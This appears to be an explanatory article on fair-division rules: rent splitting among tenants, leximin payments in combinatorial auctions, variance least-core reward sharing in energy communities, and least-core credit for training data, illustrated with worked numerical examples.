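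Tenants can profit by lying about their values. Suppose the rent is $1,000, one tenant values room 1 at $700 and room 2 at $300, and the other values each at $500. The maximin rule sets rents of $600 and $400, and both tenants gain $100. If the first tenant claims to value room 1 at only $520 and room 2 at $480, the rent for room 1 falls to $510. The first tenant's true gain rises to $190, and the other's falls to $10. Claiming less than $500 for room 1 would backfire, because the other tenant would get that room. Gal and colleagues note that no envy-free rule can prevent such gains. They expect little manipulation in practice because most users don't know how the algorithm works or what their housemates will enter.

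### Budgets and rent limits

Some tenants can't afford the rent that matches their stated values. One Spliddit user complained, "I was assigned an option that was too expensive for me." *Fair Rent Division on a Budget* (Procaccia, Velez and Yu, 2018) sets a maximum payment for each tenant, but an envy-free division within those limits may not exist. For example, if two tenants both value one room at $800 and the other at $200, an envy-free division of their $1,000 rent must price the first room at $800, which neither can pay on a budget of $600.

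Budgets also make the choice of best matching matter. Suppose both tenants value room 1 at the whole rent and room 2 at nothing, but only one of them has any money. Giving room 1 to either tenant is a best matching, but only giving it to the tenant with money is affordable. Procaccia and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a suitable matching whenever one exists. They also prove that maximin still produces the smallest possible gap.

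*Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) allows each tenant a different budget for each room and adds minimum and maximum rents. Its algorithms raise some rents and lower others at steady rates until another tenant is about to become envious or a rent reaches its limit. They find an envy-free division under the maximin, leximin, leximax or minimum spread rule, or show that no envy-free division meets the limits.

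With rent limits, leximin and minimum spread can give different divisions. In one example, four tenants pay a total of 4, room 4 must cost exactly 2, and no other room may cost more than 2. Tenant 4 values room 4 at 2 and so always gains nothing. Leximin gives gains of (20, 17, 5, 0), and minimum spread gives (19, 19, 4, 0). Minimum spread lowers the largest gain from 20 to 19, but it also lowers tenant 3's gain, the second smallest, from 5 to 4.

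The minimum rent causes this. It keeps the poorest tenant from becoming better off whatever the others pay, so no chain connects that tenant to the richest. A budget alone can't have this effect. If a rich tenant can't pay more because of their own budget or that of someone linked to them, the same obstacle exists in every division, so the gap is unavoidable.

### Rents that survive a change of mind

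Maximin rents are often only just envy-free. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Charlie share an apartment that costs $1,000. Spliddit charges them $100, $500 and $400, and each gains $200. Bob values his own room at $700 and Alice's at $300, so he would gain the same in hers. If he finds a defect after moving in and values his room at only $600, he will envy Alice.

Their alternative, the lexislack rule, applies leximin to the margins by which each tenant prefers their own room to each of the others. It resembles the nucleolus, which applies leximin to the surpluses of groups. In the example it charges $200, $450 and $350, so every tenant prefers their own room by at least $150, and Bob would not become envious if he discovered the defect. The gains are now $100, $250 and $250, so Alice gives up half of her gain to make everyone more secure against envy.

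Peters and colleagues tested the rules on 1,000 Spliddit apartments by adding random errors to the tenants' values. Lexislack's rents stayed envy-free much more often than maximin's and did about as well as rents the researchers had optimized for this kind of error. Tenants who have seen the rooms only briefly may prefer this protection, but it makes their gains less equal.

### Leximin among bidders

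In a combinatorial auction, people bid on packages of items, such as radio licences for neighbouring regions. The auctioneer finds the combination of bids with the highest total value and then decides what the winners pay. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, each winner gains what their presence adds to that total. Honest bidding is then every bidder's best strategy, but the seller can end up with very little revenue.

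Cheng, Kong and colleagues give an example with three items in *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*. Bidder 1 bids 2 for *a*, bidder 2 bids 2 for *b*, and bidder 3 bids 2 for *c*. Bidder 4 bids 2 for *a* and *b* together, and bidder 5 bids 2 for *b* and *c* together. The first three win, with bids totalling 6. Under VCG they all pay nothing, so the seller would do better to sell *a* and *b* to bidder 4 for 2.

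A core-selecting rule sets payments that rule out such deals. The agents are the seller and the bidders, and a group without the seller is worth nothing. With $\pi_i$ for bidder $i$'s gain and $w(S)$ for the highest total value of the bids from a group $S$, the core requires

$$\sum_{i\notin S}\pi_i\ \le\ w(N)-w(S)\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ of bidders.}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all bidders. In the example, bidders 1 and 2 can gain at most 2 together, and so can bidders 2 and 3.

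The usual rule for choosing within this core is the minimum-revenue rule, which maximizes the bidders' total gain. Sellers have used it for radio spectrum and online advertising. In the example, it gives bidder 2 no gain. Cheng and colleagues propose applying leximin to the bidders' gains instead.

| Rule | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG (not stable) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
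| Minimum revenue | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leximin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Minimum variance, seller included | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Leximax, seller included | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows have to include the seller because the bidders' total gain is not fixed. Bidders can lose money to the seller, so applying leximax or minimum variance to the bidders alone would make every winner pay their full bid. Every bidder would then gain zero, which is levelling down inside the core. Leximin avoids this because it never lowers one bidder's gain unless doing so benefits another bidder who is no better off than the first.

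Cheng and colleagues prove that leximin gives each bidder at least $1/k$ of the most they could get in the core, where $k$ is the number of winners. But with three winners, the bidders' total gain can fall to three quarters of what it would be under minimum revenue, as in the example, and with ten winners it can fall to one third.

Their simulations cover 300 artificial auctions with 64 items and 1,000 bids each.

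| Average per auction | VCG | Minimum revenue | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 11,662 | 12,001 | 12,027 |
| Bidders' total gain | 513 | 174 | 147 |
| Smallest gain of a winner | 5.03 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Winners with no gain | 1.7% | 28.6% | 1.7% |

The table's minimum-revenue rule breaks ties by choosing the point closest to zero gains. With the version that chooses the point closest to VCG, 31.6% of the winners gain nothing. Leximin lowers that share to the VCG level, which is the lowest possible because a bidder who gains nothing under VCG gains nothing anywhere in the core.

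Under leximin, the bidders' total gain falls by about 15%. Cheng and colleagues call this fall "tiny", which it is compared with the seller's revenue. All of it goes to the seller, who already receives nearly 99% of the value of the auction. The better-off bidders lose so that the poorest can gain a little, but most of what they lose goes to the seller, the richest agent.

The algorithm raises all the winners' gains at the same rate. When a group constraint stops some gains from rising, the algorithm freezes those and keeps raising the rest. To find the constraint that matters, it reduces each bid by the bidder's proposed gain and solves the auction again. If a different set of bids now wins, the bidders who made them form the group that would object. The program was faster than the standard one for minimum revenue in all six types of auction, by factors of about 1.5 to 3.

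Bidders can gain by misreporting under both minimum revenue and leximin. Suppose bidder 2 values item *b* at 2 but bids only a small positive amount $x$. Bidder 2 still wins, because the three winning bids total $4+x$ and the best alternative totals 4. Under minimum revenue, bidder 2 pays $x$ and gains $2-x$, compared with zero from an honest bid. Under leximin, bidder 2 pays $x/2$ and gains $2-x/2$, compared with 1 from an honest bid. Lying adds less under leximin here because an honest bid already earns more. If bidders 1 and 2 both bid low, bidder 4 wins and bidders 1 and 2 get nothing.

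The simulations treat every bid as the bidder's true value, so they can't show how fair the results would be once bidders adapted to the rule.

### Sharing the gains of an energy community

An energy community is a group of households, companies and public bodies that coordinate how they produce and use electricity. Under Italian and EU rules, it earns a reward for energy that one member supplies to the grid while another member uses the same amount. A company called an aggregator can coordinate the members' investments and consumption. The worth of the whole group is what the members gain together compared with acting separately, and this gain has to be divided.

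*Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which members can't share energy without the aggregator. Suppose two producers can each supply one unit, one consumer needs one unit, and the reward is 1 per unit shared. Either producer can replace the other, so both get nothing in the core, like the owners of the right gloves in the glove market. The aggregator and the consumer split the reward of 1.

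Bigi and colleagues prove that the core is never empty if joining is free, but can be empty if each member pays an admission fee. With a fee of 0.1 for each of the three users, the whole community earns 0.7, but would earn 0.8 without the second producer. That producer can't receive less than zero, so the other three can get at most 0.7, which is less than the 0.8 they could earn on their own.

Fioriti, Bigi and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Least Core*, consider the variance core, which is another name for the minimum variance rule, and the variance least core. The second applies the same rule within the least core, the set of divisions that make the smallest group surplus as large as possible, so it gives an answer even when the core is empty. When it is possible to give every group more than its worth, the variance least core does so, which makes small errors in the estimated worths less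 likely to cause anyone to leave.

The margin can make the division much less equal. In the earlier four-agent game with a total of 12, agent 1 can earn 7 with either agent 2 or agent 3, and minimum variance gives (4, 3, 3, 2). Agents 1 and 2 as a pair, agent 3 alone and agent 4 alone have a combined surplus of 12 − 7 = 5, so the smallest surplus can't exceed 1.67. Only the division (7, 1.67, 1.67, 1.67) reaches that level. It is therefore the only division in the least core, and applying minimum variance there can't make the shares more equal.

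### Adding groups only when they object

A community with 100 members and an aggregator has more than $10^{30}$ possible groups, and finding the worth of just one means solving an optimization problem. Fioriti and colleagues avoid listing them all by using row generation, a method that adds constraints only as they are needed. For the variance core it works as follows:

1. Start with a short list of groups and find the division with the smallest variance that satisfies them.
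2. Search for the group with the smallest surplus under that division.
3. If that surplus is negative, add the group to the list and repeat. Otherwise the division is stable, and the search ends.

In the example market, the method needs only two of the fourteen groups smaller than the whole market to find the minimum variance division. With no constraints, everyone gets 42.5. The group with the largest shortfall is u1 and v2, who together have 85 but could earn 110. Adding this group to the list changes the division to (55, 30, 30, 55) for u1, u2, v1 and v2. Now u2 and v2 have 85 but could earn 100. Adding them gives (47.5, 37.5, 22.5, 62.5), which no group can improve on, so it is the minimum variance division.

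For the variance least core, the first stage uses the same back-and-forth to find the largest possible margin, and the second minimizes the variance while guaranteeing every group that margin. Finding the worst-treated group is the hard step. Fioriti and colleagues give each member a variable that is 1 if the member belongs to the group and 0 if not, and use a standard solver to choose the members and plan their energy use at the same time.

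The researchers tested row generation on simulated Italian energy communities with 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 members. For 10 and 20 members they also computed the answer by listing every group, and the two methods agreed to within the solver's tolerance. Row generation was about 20 times faster with 10 members and more than 16,000 times faster with 20, where listing every group took over two months. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the community. For 100 members the researchers accepted a looser tolerance of 5% or €100.

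The tests also show why a rule for choosing within the core matters. When the two methods only had to find some division in the core or the least core, they gave the same people very different shares. Adding the variance criterion made the shares match.

Fioriti and colleagues compare these rules with the Shapley value and the nucleolus on their properties and computing cost.

| Rule | Always a single answer | In the core whenever possible | Computation |
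|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | No | Needs the worth of every group |
| Nucleolus | Yes | Yes | Continues past the first margin to all later ones |
| Variance core | Only if the core is not empty | Yes | Row generation, one stage |
| Variance least core | Yes | Yes | Row generation, two stages |

The team's open-source software includes all four, and EnergyCommunity.jl's *Supported fair allocation methods* explains them for users. Ferrucci, Fioriti and Poli (2025), in *Reward allocation in Energy Communities by size, composition and prosumers penetration*, have since applied the variance least core to 64 simulated communities that differ in size, in the share of members who produce energy, and in how varied the members are.

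The simulations show that the computation is practical, but they give weaker evidence of fairness. Fioriti and colleagues built the larger communities by copying the same ten users, and they cite the nearly identical rewards of identical users as evidence of fairness. But any rule that picks a single division and ignores names must treat interchangeable members equally, even if it is unfair to everyone else. The margin shrank as the community grew and levelled off at 50 to 100 members. This is also partly a result of copying, because the margin can't exceed half of what the least important member adds, and one of ten identical users adds little.

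The variance formula counts a household, a factory and the aggregator as one agent each and tries to make their shares equal. Bigi and colleagues point out that the aggregator makes the community possible but otherwise contributes less than the members do. Using the formula means assuming, without argument, that a for-profit company has the same claim to equality as a family. The researchers in these studies did not ask members what they thought of their rewards, whereas Gal and colleagues did ask tenants.

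### Credit for a joint result

The variance least core also appears in machine learning. In 2021, Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia proposed using the least core to measure how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's accuracy. A group of data points is worth the accuracy of a model trained on that group alone. When the least core contains several divisions, the rule selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, and therefore the smallest variance.

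Lloyd Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that hands out exactly the total, treats interchangeable contributors alike, gives nothing to a contributor who adds nothing to any group, and is linear, which means that the credits for two tasks add up to the credits for the tasks combined. The least-norm rule has the first three properties but can't be linear, because it differs from the Shapley value, for example in the glove market. If a model is scored on two tests, the credits for the combined score may therefore differ from the sum of the credits for each test.
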